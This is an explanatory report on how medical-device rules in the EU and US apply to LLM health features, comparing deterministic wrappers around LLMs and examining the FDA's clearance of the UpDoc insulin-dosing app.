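TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* criticized the Council's position the same day. TÜV-Verband represents German testing companies, including some notified bodies. It welcomed parts of the reform but warned that fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI would leave gaps. It would prefer to reward makers that have a proven record of quality with lighter, cheaper checks. Its members have a financial interest in keeping independent checks, but they also see product faults that the public never hears about.

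Rule 11 is the part of the reform that matters most for consumer LLM features. If a new version moved some symptom chatbots from class IIa to class I, their makers could certify them without a notified body. Those chatbots would then no longer meet the second condition for high-risk AI, so the AI Act's requirements on data, logs and oversight would also stop applying, unless the product fell into another high-risk category such as emergency triage.

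## How does a deterministic wrapper work, and which failures can it stop?

US and EU rules both rank safe design above warnings, and for an LLM feature safe design often means a deterministic wrapper. There are several kinds of wrapper, and many products combine them. To compare them, suppose a parent types this into the fever app: "She's 22 lb and burning up, how much paracetamol can she have?"

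### Fixing the model and its settings

The least restrictive measure is to let the LLM write the answer but try to keep that answer from changing. The developer requests a dated version of the model, sets the temperature to zero and keeps the prompt the same. The parent then gets the reply to which the model assigns the highest probability. This is barely a wrapper, since no separate code limits what the model can write, but it takes little work.

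On an ordinary server, setting an LLM's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee that it will give the same answer to the same prompt. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reported that Qwen3-235B, an open model, gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The most common answer appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

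The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, but if it starts with 10^20, subtracts 10^20 and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The reply to one parent therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the service. The effect is usually too small to matter, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the text after that point may then differ.

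When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new calculations were slower, however. A test job on a smaller model took 55 seconds instead of the usual 26, or 42 after the researchers improved one component. *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding a single request for repeatable output to a busy server cut its total output by 56%. Newer methods are faster, and *CoRun* (2026) kept outputs repeatable while processing 15% to 324% more text than the earlier approach.

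A developer who rents a model can't make these changes without the supplier. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors can change the answers, as batch size can. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that caching, in which a server reuses its work on text it has already processed, can also change answers, even when the server handles one request at a time. It also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. Some services let developers fix the "seed" that determines the random draws, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed has no effect on these other sources of variation.

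### Why a repeatable answer can still be wrong

Both versions of Feynman's birthplace were correct because Queens is part of New York City, so removing the variation did not make that sentence more accurate.

When the model's first choice is wrong, removing random variation can make things worse. Suppose a parent writes "she's 22", meaning pounds, and the model gives kilograms a probability of 60% and pounds 40%. If the software samples from these probabilities, about two in five such parents get the right weight. At a temperature of zero, it always picks kilograms, so none do. If the probabilities were reversed, all of them would. Repeated runs at zero also give the same answer, so the developer doesn't see the disagreement that would reveal an ambiguous message and may mistake a consistent error for a reliable reading.

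In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge whether a mental health chatbot's replies followed written safety rules, one of which required a crisis line in certain cases. The LLM returned the same verdicts in all three runs. But of the 65 replies that contained a crisis number, it faulted 55 for not having one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether a crisis resource was present, it answered correctly for 54 of those 55.

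### Choosing from approved text

In a stricter design, the LLM chooses a reply instead of writing one. It receives the parent's message with a numbered list of texts that clinicians have approved, and it returns a number. Fixed code checks that the number is on the list and displays the matching text, such as the dosing table from the medicine's label. If the LLM returns anything else, the code displays a default message.

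Clinicians can now review every sentence that a user could see, and an invented drug or dose can't reach the parent. The developer can test the LLM's choices by sending it thousands of messages and counting how often it picks the right text. However, the LLM may still choose badly when a message is unlike those in the test. If the parent had added that the child was hard to wake, it would be wrong to show the dosing table, even though the table would still be accurate.

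Real products often loosen this design. *Engaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based chatbots in digital health*, a 2026 review, describes Wysa, a mental health app that uses LLMs to select or phrase replies from a library vetted by clinicians. The guarantee holds when the model only selects a reply, but a model that rephrases "no more than four doses in 24 hours" could drop "no more than". QuitBot, an app for people giving up smoking, answers from a scripted library when it can and passes questions its developers didn't anticipate to a version of GPT-3.5. The messages that have been tested least therefore go to the part of the app with the fewest constraints.

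### Turning speech into fields for a rules engine

In the second version of the fever app, the LLM turns the message into fields: weight 22, unit pounds, medicine paracetamol. Fixed code, known as a rules engine, converts the weight to about 10 kilograms, multiplies it by 15 milligrams per kilogram and shows a dose of 150 milligrams.

*MedCalc-Bench*, a test of medical calculation, separates three main kinds of LLM error: not knowing the right formula, taking the wrong number from the patient's notes, and getting the arithmetic wrong. A rules engine handles the formula and the arithmetic, but the LLM can still extract the wrong number. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a 2026 review, reports a test in which purpose-built calculators cut wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for systems built on GPT models and from 88% to 16% for those built on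 Llama models. Even an error rate of 4.8% would be far too high for calculating doses.

It matters which tasks the developer gives to the LLM and which to the code. *Using large language models to extract information from pediatric clinical reports* found in 2025 that the best models copied plain facts from children's records almost perfectly, but no model satisfactorily calculated a child's age in months. Today's models are much better at arithmetic, but the fever app has no reason to rely on the LLM for this, because the LLM can copy the date of birth and the code can calculate the age.

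Amazon Pharmacy has used this design with real prescriptions. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, MEDIC. A small, early language model extracts the dose, route and frequency from a doctor's instructions, and fixed code assembles them into directions for the patient. The code stops if a field conflicts with the drug database, the frequency is missing or a field has two values. During a trial in the working pharmacy, near misses (errors that staff caught before they reached a patient) fell by 33%.

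The researchers also compared MEDIC with a model trained on 1.5 million examples to write the directions itself. Across 1,200 prescriptions, that model produced about 1.5 times as many potential near misses as MEDIC. But in the roughly 80% of cases where MEDIC's rules let it continue, the other model made about 40% fewer errors. MEDIC had fewer potential near misses overall because it stopped on the hard cases, which the other model answered with unwarranted confidence.

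In a pharmacy, technicians can take over when the software stops, and pharmacists check the result. The fever app has only the parent, so it needs another fallback, such as a form with a box for the weight and a choice of pounds or kilograms.

### Retrieving approved sources

With retrieval, the app searches a library of approved documents and gives the relevant passages to the LLM, which writes an answer from them. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Chatbot* describes an HIV-prevention chatbot with a knowledge base that physicians and researchers review and its developers update every month.

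For the fever app, the search might find the American label for children's paracetamol. Its 160-milligram row starts at 24 pounds, and the instruction for lighter children is to ask a doctor. For a lighter child, an LLM that reads the table correctly will pass on that instruction, but one that picks the nearest row will recommend 160 milligrams and still cite a real label.

The developer can test whether the search finds the right passage, and fixed code can confirm that every cited document exists. It is much harder to test whether each sentence of the answer follows from the passage. Some systems decline to answer when their confidence is low. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 chatbots, describes one, TeaBot, that abstains when its confidence falls below a set threshold.

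### Filtering the output

A filter checks the LLM's reply before the user sees it. In the fever app, fixed code could look for any number followed by "mg" and block the reply unless the number matched the formula's result. Filters like this work well for errors that a programmer can describe exactly.

*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) describes a deterministic wrapper for an LLM that translated Japanese reports of drug side effects into English. The wrapper used drug dictionaries to flag any medicine that appeared in only one of the two texts. It caught every invented drug name in a random sample of 20 cases, an encouraging result from a small test. It could miss a slightly misspelled name, and it wasn't designed to catch wrong dates, which reviewers found in 60% of the translations.

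Bad medical reasoning is harder to describe in code. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, put five fixed-rule checks around five LLMs, including whether a reply was complete and whether the model had overstepped its authority. When the system could withhold a failing reply and refer the case to a clinician, at most 6% of the replies that got through broke a rule. Without that option, the figure ranged from 0% to 50%, depending on the model. The 0% to 50% range is more relevant to consumer apps, which usually have no clinician on call.

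In a larger test of another model, where the system could replace an answer with advice to consult a provider, none of the delivered replies broke a rule. An emergency physician reviewed 50 cases from that test. Of the 30 replies that had passed every check, the physician rated five as potentially harmful, two of them catastrophically so. The mistakes included a misread laboratory result and a missed neurological emergency. The physician rated none of the 20 intercepted cases as harmful, but all of them lacked critical information because the system had replaced the answer. One reviewer and 50 cases can't establish a reliable rate of harm, but they do show that a reply can pass every check and still be dangerous.

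A developer can try to make the filter cover more cases by having an LLM interpret the conversation for it. Besides the LLM judge, Lyu and colleagues tested a filter in which an LLM answers 15 questions about the user's message and the chatbot's reply, while fixed code checks whether the reply contains the number 988 or 911. Fixed rules, written with help from two trainee clinicians, then use these 16 facts to decide whether to pass, amend or block the reply. The researchers checked the rules against all 393,216 valid combinations of facts, which proves that the rules are consistent with one another. But 15 of the facts come from an LLM, and the rules will apply them even if they are wrong.

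The filter also treated any uncertain fact as a sign of danger, so it left only 56 replies unchanged in a test on 500 borderline but mostly harmless prompts. Revising the rules and the questions put to the LLM raised the share of replies it blocked from 6% to 16%, mainly because the LLM answered the reworded questions differently. The researchers conclude that the filter isn't ready for users.

### Stopping the chat in an emergency

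A fixed trigger checks the incoming message. If the parent writes that the child is floppy and won't wake up, the app ends the chat and shows the emergency number, so the LLM can't offer a dose. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a chatbot that bypassed ChatGPT when it detected talk of suicide or self-harm and gave users crisis line details. Suzy, a chatbot for people recovering from drug and alcohol problems, likewise sends every message to a "safety router" first, according to *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)*.

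The developer can test everything that happens after the trigger fires, but those tests don't show whether it fires when it should. A list of phrases is deterministic, but it will miss "she's gone all limp" unless somebody included it. A trained classifier can recognise wording that nobody listed, but the decision to stop the chat then depends on a statistical model again, sometimes another LLM.

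Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested an LLM filter of this kind made by Verily, the health company where nearly all of them work. It caught 99.0% of 900 simulated crisis messages, compared with 75.9% for a general safety filter from NVIDIA and 41.9% for one from OpenAI. However, about nine in ten of the messages stated the danger explicitly, and none was part of a longer conversation.

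The filter also flags messages from people who aren't in crisis. Suppose 2% of 10,000 messages come from people in crisis. At the rates Verily measured on its own messages, the filter would catch 198 of the 200 and wrongly flag 78 others. At the rates measured on an outside set of messages, it would catch 196 and wrongly flag nearly 1,400. At those outside rates, an app that ended the chat after every flag would cut off about seven people who weren't in crisis for each one who was.

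ChatGPT Health has a trigger that displays a banner linking to a suicide and crisis line. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that the banner appeared for only four of 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts. In one case, a patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner's behaviour was consistent within each version of this case, appearing in all 16 runs that described only the symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results.

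In the same study, ChatGPT Health never underrated textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, but it often failed to send people with a worsening asthma attack to an emergency department. A list of trigger phrases would probably have a similar weakness, because the danger of an asthma attack can depend on how it develops over several hours rather than on any one symptom.

### The fever app in numbers

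Suppose the LLM reads "22 lb" as 22 kilograms. The formula then multiplies 22 by 15 and gives 330 milligrams instead of 150. The arithmetic is correct, but the dose is more than twice what it should be. One such dose would probably do no lasting harm, but parents repeat doses, and if the app has saved the weight, it will recommend 330 milligrams every time.

The app has two checks against a wrong weight, the weight-for-age range check and then the parent's confirmation screen. Suppose, for illustration, that the LLM extracts the wrong weight in 0.5% of conversations, the range check catches 80% of those errors, and parents catch 60% of the rest. Out of 10,000 conversations, 50 would start with a wrong weight. The range check would leave ten of those errors and the confirmation screen would leave four, so four conversations in 10,000 would end in a wrong dose.

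That calculation probably overestimates how many of the remaining errors parents catch. It applies their overall detection rate to errors that passed the range check, but a weight that passes is likely to look normal to a tired parent too. Suppose 40 of the 50 wrong weights are implausible for the child's age and ten are plausible. The range check catches all 40 implausible weights and none of the plausible ones. If the developer tested the confirmation screen separately on all 50, parents might notice 28 of the implausible weights and two of the plausible ones, for a total of 30, or 60%, as before. In the finished app, parents see only the ten plausible errors and catch two.

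| Wrong weights per 10,000 conversations | Parents catch 60% of what is left | Both checks miss plausible errors |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted by the LLM | 50 | 50 |
| Left after the range check | 10 | 10 |
| Left after the parent confirms | 4 | 8 |

The number of wrong doses has doubled, even though each check performs as the developer measured when testing it alone. If parents noticed none of the plausible errors, the confirmation screen would let all ten through. The developer therefore has to test the two checks together, on realistic mistakes.

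The errors that a range check misses will often be the less dangerous ones. If a parent mentions that the child weighs 11 kilograms and her brother 14, the LLM might record the brother's weight, and the dose would be 210 milligrams instead of 165. Both weights are normal for a two-year-old, so the check would accept either. Confusing pounds with kilograms is more serious but easier to catch, as long as the range check uses the child's age. If it uses only the app's overall limits of 5 to 50 kilograms, it will accept 22 kilograms for a one-year-old who weighs 22 pounds.

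### Failures outside the software's reach

A correct answer doesn't help if the user misunderstands it. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite research in which people left out symptoms and misapplied advice even when the system gave them correct guidance. Showing the fever app's dose in millilitres can help, but checking the software can't show whether the parent pours the right amount.

The rule can also be wrong, and then the wrapper applies it to everyone. The fever app's formula gives 150 milligrams for a 22-pound child, but the American label gives no dose for that child. Whether the app should follow the formula or the label is a medical decision. If the developer tests all of the roughly 64,000 combinations of age and weight against the same formula, every test will pass even if the app should have followed the label.

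The table lists five kinds of failure and the designs that can stop them. It omits fixing the model version and temperature because doing so stops none of these failures, though it can make them easier to reproduce.

| Failure | Designs that can stop it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Approved text, if the LLM only selects it; a rules engine, for the values it calculates; retrieval and output filters, in part | A false statement that uses familiar names and numbers |
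| Wrong extraction | Range checks and confirmation by the user | A wrong value that looks plausible |
| Missed emergency | A fixed trigger that runs before the LLM | Unusual wording, or an emergency that develops gradually |
| Misunderstood advice | None reliably; approved wording and doses in millilitres can help | Mistakes that only tests with real users would reveal |
| Wrong rule | None | The same mistake for every user the rule covers, until someone reviews the rule |

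## What did the FDA clear when it cleared UpDoc?

UpDoc is an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or chat, and software calculates the dose from a plan their clinician has set. The app resembles the second version of the fever app, in which an LLM collects the numbers and a formula uses them. The company says the conversational part of UpDoc uses LLMs. But no LLM appears in the FDA's public documents on the app, and a government spokesperson later said that the agency had not yet authorised a device with generative AI.

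### A prescription app for use at home

The FDA received the company's 510(k) submission, numbered K253281, on 29 September 2025 and cleared the app on 23 December. The clearance letter from the FDA (2025) puts it in class II, for moderate-risk devices, as a drug dose calculator. (The regulation for that category is named after calculators of lung function.)

UpDoc is a prescription app that patients use at home after a trained clinician sets up their treatment plan. It is for people aged 18 or over with type 2 diabetes and is not suitable for type 1. Someone who downloads a symptom chatbot usually has no clinician to choose its limits or review its records, so the clearance is only indirect evidence of what the FDA would accept in an over-the-counter consumer app.

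### From a spoken reading to a dose

The clinician uses a web portal to choose the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rules for adjusting the dose. This treatment plan also covers what the app should do about high or low readings and related symptoms. The patient uses a phone app. A cloud application supports both the portal and the app, and has two parts, a Conversation Service, which the company calls the UpDoc Agent, and a Clinical Service.

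Suppose a patient takes 20 units of long-acting insulin a day and has a target glucose of 80 to 130 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) before breakfast. One morning the patient tells the app, "One sixty-two, took my twenty last night, feeling fine." The Conversation Service has to turn this into data: a fasting glucose of 162, a dose of 20 units and no symptoms. The Clinical Service then applies the plan. If the plan adds two units when recent readings are too high, the new dose is 22 units, and the app reports it to the patient.

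The FDA documents place the dose calculation in the cloud application but don't specify which service performs it, though the Clinical Service seems most likely. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) gives the same interpretation and describes a similar division of work in one of UpDoc's patents, where an LLM collects the facts and a clinical algorithm sets the dose. Innolitics acknowledges that the patent doesn't prove the cleared product works this way.

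Patients can also type their readings, or connect a Bluetooth glucose meter or continuous glucose monitor. A connected meter sends the number directly, so the Conversation Service can't introduce a speech recognition error. The app still depends on the patient to report symptoms.

### How much the safeguards limit a mistake

By default, UpDoc can't change a dose by more than 20% at a time, although the clinician can set a different limit. Under the default limit, the next dose for a patient on 20 units must be between 16 and 24. If the Conversation Service recorded the reading of 162 as 262, the plan might lead to a larger increase, but the patient would still get no more than 24 units.

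The limit applies to each change, so it slows a run of errors without stopping it. Three increases of 20% would take the patient from 20 units to nearly 35. With some insulins the clinician can allow an increase every three days, so this could happen in little more than a week. The maximum dose in the plan would eventually stop the rise. Reductions can happen daily, and repeated reductions prompt a review by the clinician.

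UpDoc also responds to symptoms, though it doesn't diagnose them. If the patient reports a symptom listed in the plan, the app may change the dose, or it may lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the symptom isn't in the plan, the app always locks. This design is more cautious than a trigger that responds only to listed phrases.

But the lock works only if the Conversation Service recognises that the patient has reported a symptom. If a patient says, "One forty, bit wobbly this morning," and the service records only the number, the app won't lock.

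The most dangerous mistake may be recording a low reading as a high one. A blood sugar of 62 mg/dL is too low, and the app should advise the patient to eat something sweet, for example. If the service records 162, the patient doesn't get that advice and may be told to take more insulin. The 20% limit would reduce the harm, but even a small increase in insulin is the wrong treatment for low blood sugar.

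### The predicate: a dose calculator with a keypad

UpDoc's predicate is d-Nav, Hygieia's insulin dose calculator, which the FDA cleared in February 2019. Its own predicate was an older calculator that could run on a Palm Pilot. The public summary for d-Nav, reproduced in Innolitics' *d-Nav System*, describes much the same arrangement as UpDoc's, in which a clinician sets the plan, the patient enters readings at home, and the app updates the dose without the clinician approving each change.

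| | d-Nav | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|
| Entering data | Keypad or linked glucose meter | Keypad, voice, chat or linked device |
| Symptoms | Not among the patient's inputs | Can change the dose or lock the app |
| Largest single change | 20%, or 30% for some increases | 20% unless the clinician sets another limit |
| Dose increases | Weekly at most | Every 3 to 10 days, as the clinician decides |
| Dose reductions | Daily | Daily, with a clinician's review if they repeat |
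| PCCP | No | Yes |

The company lists voice and chat entry as a key difference from d-Nav in its summary, which the FDA publishes with the letter. The company says it tested the new features to make sure UpDoc was as safe and effective as its predicate.

The agency's comparison is shorter. The table of differences in FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* has one entry, the insulins each device supports, and the text below it adds the PCCP. The difference in insulins is smaller than it looks, because d-Nav's list uses brand names such as Lantus and UpDoc's uses generic names. Voice and text entry appear in the description of what UpDoc is for, but not in the table. The published comparison doesn't show whether the reviewers examined the conversational interface closely.

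### What the company tested

The company submitted test results for the software, its cybersecurity and its *human factors*, meaning whether the intended users can operate it without dangerous mistakes. The summary states, "No clinical testing was performed." That isn't unusual for this type of device, since a developer can often show equivalence without a clinical trial. The public summary for d-Nav reports no clinical trial either.

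FDA reviewers treated the software as having a "major level of concern", the highest level in the agency's older system, because a wrong insulin dose can seriously hurt someone. They found the requirements, risk analysis and test evidence acceptable. In the human factors studies, patients with varying experience of technology and diabetes could perform the critical tasks safely, and so could clinicians. The document doesn't say how many people took part or how many patients spoke to the app instead of typing.

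It doesn't report how often the Conversation Service records the wrong number, either. The reviewers refer to "comprehensive testing across anticipated use scenarios", which could mean thousands of readings spoken in different accents in noisy kitchens, or a few dozen typed ones. Innolitics argues that extraction is the main risk in this design because the model might pass the wrong facts to the dosing code. It also notes that the public record doesn't give the model's name, version, temperature setting, prompts or validation method.

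The FDA may have seen all of this. Public summaries leave out most of a submission, so a missing test result doesn't show that the company never ran the test. But without the result, outsiders can't judge whether the extraction was good enough, and other developers can't find out what error rate the FDA accepted.

### The earlier trial at Stanford

UpDoc's founders, Ashwin Nayak and Sharif Vakili, tested voice-guided insulin dosing in patients before they started the company. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (2023), they and their colleagues randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes at four Stanford clinics to one of two groups for eight weeks. All the participants needed to start or adjust once-daily *basal* insulin, the long-acting kind.

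Half the patients got an Amazon smart speaker with a program that asked each day about their blood sugar and insulin, then told them their dose. Each conversation took about two minutes. The other half had their usual care, an online log to fill in, and a speaker that reminded them to fill it in.

| Result | Voice program | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
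| Patients who reached their blood sugar target | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Average change in fasting blood sugar | Down 46 mg/dL | Up 23 mg/dL |
| Insulin adherence, from patients' logs | 83% | 50% |
| Average number of dose adjustments | 7.3 | 1.6 |

These differences are large for such a small trial, but the voice interface may not have caused them. Patients who used the program had their dose adjusted more than four times as often, which Nayak and colleagues consider one of the main reasons for the improvement. They didn't compare the program with an ordinary phone app that followed the same rules. The usual-care group also got worse during the trial, which may have exaggerated the benefit, and some of its low adherence may simply reflect patients not filling in their logs.

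The program looked safe, with no severe episodes of low blood sugar in either group and a similar number of mild ones (11 with the program, 10 without). But 16 users are too few to rule out rare harms. Even with no severe episodes among them in eight weeks, the true rate could be as high as about 17%, with 95% confidence.

The trial provides even less evidence about an LLM. Nayak and colleagues describe their program as "rules based and deterministic", and they mention LLMs only as a recent advance that might make such tools more engaging. The program ran on Amazon's Alexa and handled only basal insulin. The cleared product is a phone app that accepts chat as well as speech, considers symptoms, and also supports mealtime and premixed insulins. *Are Doctors Getting Replaced?*, published by Oxeon, an investor in UpDoc, calls the company's platform "validated" in the Stanford trial. That claim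 is too strong because the trial supports frequent dose adjustment by fixed rules but can't show how accurately a different conversational system extracts the readings.

### Future changes and "deterministic insulin dosing logic"

The FDA also approved a PCCP, which lets the company make certain planned changes without a new submission. (The decision summary announces six categories of change but lists five.) The company can:

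- adjust default settings and clinical definitions, including which symptoms the system recognises
- add new insulins
- add dosing features, such as counting carbohydrates
- redesign the interface or translate it, for example into Spanish or Mandarin
- add new ways to enter data

All these changes must "maintain deterministic insulin dosing logic without altering core clinical decision-making". So the company could write fixed code that adjusts a dose for the carbohydrates in a meal, but it couldn't use the PCCP to let an LLM choose the dose.

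This is a condition in one company's plan, not a general FDA rule. It applies only to the dosing, so it doesn't stop the Conversation Service from passing on 162 instead of 62.

Under the plan, updated software must pass every automated test, and data imported from another source must match manually entered values with "zero tolerance for deviation". Code that copies a number from a glucose meter can meet that standard. It is less clear how the standard would apply to voice commands, which the plan gives as an example of a new way to enter data. An LLM that makes rare, random mistakes could pass such a test by luck.

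Replacing an LLM isn't on the list. If the Conversation Service relies on a supplier's model and the supplier retires it, the company will have to decide whether the replacement needs a new 510(k). Under the plan, a Mandarin version of the instructions and menus counts as an interface change, but understanding blood sugar readings spoken in Mandarin would be a new task for the Conversation Service, which the company would need to test separately.

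### Did the FDA clear an LLM?

UpDoc didn't publicise the clearance until six months later, on 25 June 2026, when it announced that its app was the first cleared medical software in which patients talk to an LLM (UpDoc, 2026).

The public FDA documents neither confirm nor contradict this. They mention voice and chat interfaces and an "Agent", but don't use the terms "large language model" or "artificial intelligence". Earlier in June, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. That was before the company's announcement, so the researchers may not have known about an LLM in UpDoc.

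The September statement is harder to explain. Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none yet enabled by generative AI. The same article quotes Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive, praising the FDA's August discussion paper, but doesn't mention his company's claim to have the first cleared device with LLMs.

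Both statements could be true. The FDA may have known about the LLM but not counted UpDoc as a generative AI device, because fixed code produces the medical output. This explanation fits the public record best, but nobody has confirmed it.

It is also possible that the version the FDA reviewed had no LLM. The Stanford program had conducted spoken check-ins without one. But Innolitics cites reports from January 2024 that the company was using several LLMs, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM. The company could have submitted a simpler version, or the spokesperson could have been mistaken.

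In June, Innolitics also wondered whether the company was announcing a newer clearance that wasn't yet in the FDA's database. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* and Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* both connect the announcement to the December letter. Even a second clearance wouldn't resolve the contradiction, because the spokesperson's statement covered every device the FDA had authorised.

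The company's announcement also describes a broader product than the FDA documents do. In its example, the platform detects that a patient's blood sugar is drifting, adjusts the insulin, triggers a follow-up test and writes up the episode in the patient's medical record. The FDA documents cover the insulin instructions but don't mention ordering tests. Some of the other tasks, such as record-keeping, may not be device functions. In September, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US government health research funder, had chosen it to lead development of an "autonomous" clinical AI system. If that system made its own treatment decisions, it would need a new authorisation.

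### What kind of precedent is it?

Several commentators see the clearance as a model for other developers. McGuireWoods thinks it shows a viable route for devices with patient-facing LLMs, though developers will have to make the case for each product. Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) reports another law firm's view that it may be a "regulatory blueprint", in which the LLM handles the conversation and separate software makes the clinical decisions. Steptoe attributes the clearance to "keeping the model away from the decisions", and expects later companies to give the model a slightly larger part in the decisions with each product. Innolitics suggests that the FDA probably accepted a 510(k) instead of requiring De Novo because the design was narrow.

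These readings are plausible, but they come from firms that advise device makers, and they depend on the company's word that the cleared product contains an LLM. In 2024 the FDA considered it "likely" that a generative device would raise different questions of safety from a conventional predicate. If the reviewers knew they were assessing an LLM, they decided that an LLM with a narrow enough role doesn't raise such questions, which would be an important precedent. If the version they reviewed had no LLM, they cleared a dose calculator with a voice interface, and the clearance is little evidence of how the FDA would assess an LLM.

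A competitor can now cite UpDoc as a predicate for a dose calculator that patients talk to. If the competitor discloses that an LLM extracts the readings, the reviewer may ask how often the LLM gets them wrong. UpDoc's public file contains no error rate for comparison.

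## Do the rules push developers toward deterministic wrappers?

In UpDoc, fixed code sets the dose and the LLM only handles the conversation. The founders might have built the app this way without the FDA, even though the design looks shaped by regulation. They had already chosen fixed dosing rules for their Stanford trial, which ended three months before they started the company, according to Digital Health Insights. Showing that device rules cause wrappers would require evidence that developers would otherwise have given their LLMs more freedom.

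### How the rules could favour fixed code

The FDA doesn't require deterministic software, and the MDR probably doesn't either, so any pressure has to come mainly from the work of producing evidence. A fixed formula often has an older calculator as its predicate device, each test has one right answer, and the formula doesn't change when a supplier retires an LLM. A developer whose LLM writes open-ended advice has none of these advantages.

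Mental health software shows both the advantage of a scripted program and its limits. Scott (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, lists three prescription products in the agency's category for computerised behavioural therapy: reSET, reSET-O and Somryst. According to the FDA summary of its November 2025 advisory meeting, existing device regulations cover such products when they contain no AI and patients use them alongside their usual care. A scripted therapy program could cite one of them as a predicate, while a generative program raises new questions, such as what the control group in its trial should receive. But the existing rules also require well-controlled clinical trials, software validation and a hazard analysis, so although a script makes the software easier to test, the developer still has to pay for a trial.

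If developers use deterministic wrappers to make regulatory proof easier, we would expect them to wrap the functions that regulators review and constrain others less. We would also expect the same company to use wrappers differently in countries with different rules, and wrappers to be less common in products that no device regulator reviews.

Developers have put the LLM inside a deterministic wrapper, limited their claims to wellness or administration, sought authorisation for a generative function, or left the market.

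### Wrapping the LLM

UpDoc is the main American example of a wrapped LLM in a cleared device, if the company's account of the product is right. The Nixon Law Group, which Digital Health Insights cites, thinks separating the LLM's interface from the decision-making software makes validation easier. That fits the cost explanation, although a law firm with digital health clients has a reason to present one company's success as a model for others.

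The Stanford trial used fixed rules to set doses, which shows that the founders didn't need an LLM for that task. But the trial predates today's LLMs, so they weren't choosing between the two. UpDoc shows that a wrapped product can get through FDA review, but we can't tell from it what the company would have built if the FDA had been equally willing to clear an LLM that chose doses.

### Staying outside the rules

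Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies were building administrative tools, for example, while they waited for the FDA to say what evidence it would want. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. But Erez Kaminski, who runs the compliance software company Ketryx, said some device developers were going ahead while others waited, depending on their size and appetite for risk.

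Both speakers earn money from companies that need help with regulation, so they are unlikely to call the rules simple. Their accounts are still useful because they also hear from companies that never explain their decisions in public. But the lawyer's use of "most" reflects an impression rather than a count of products.

A company can change how it describes a product without changing the code. HIT Consultant (2025) reported the launch of the therapy chatbot Ash in July 2025 as the first AI designed for therapy. In slides for the FDA's advisers, its maker, Slingshot AI, instead called it a "consumer wellbeing app" for "daily struggles like stress, relationships, and more". Dexcom likewise kept its generative glucose summaries out of FDA review by presenting them as a wellness feature.

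If a company can avoid review by changing its claims, it has less reason to spend money on a deterministic wrapper that would make its LLM easier to review. It may still need a filter to stop the LLM from making medical claims on the company's behalf.

### Seeking authorisation: RecovryAI

RecovryAI is developing a generative assistant for people recovering from hip and knee replacements. A physician prescribes it, and patients tell it how they are doing at home. If recovery seems normal, the assistant gives advice based on established clinical protocols. If something seems wrong, it alerts the care team and sends them the conversation. In March 2026 the company announced that the FDA had given the product breakthrough designation.

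FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* reserves that status for devices that offer more effective treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions and meet at least one further criterion. The developer gets faster review and more chances to consult the FDA, including about trial design. The status is not approval, and the device must still meet the usual standards of safety and effectiveness.

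By 30 June 2026, the FDA had granted 1,320 of these designations, and 210 of the devices had received marketing authorisation for the designated use. That is about 16%, but it isn't a success rate because many of the other designations are recent. The FDA generally can't reveal a designation before it authorises the device, so the public learns of pending ones only when companies announce them.

Developers can apply before they have finished their main trial, as RecovryAI did. *3 orthopedic practices complete FDA AI study* (Bosek, 2026) reported the end of patient participation on 31 July. The trial lasted 15 months and enrolled 525 patients at three centres. Its main measure is how often the assistant's judgements and advice agree with those of experienced orthopaedic surgeons.

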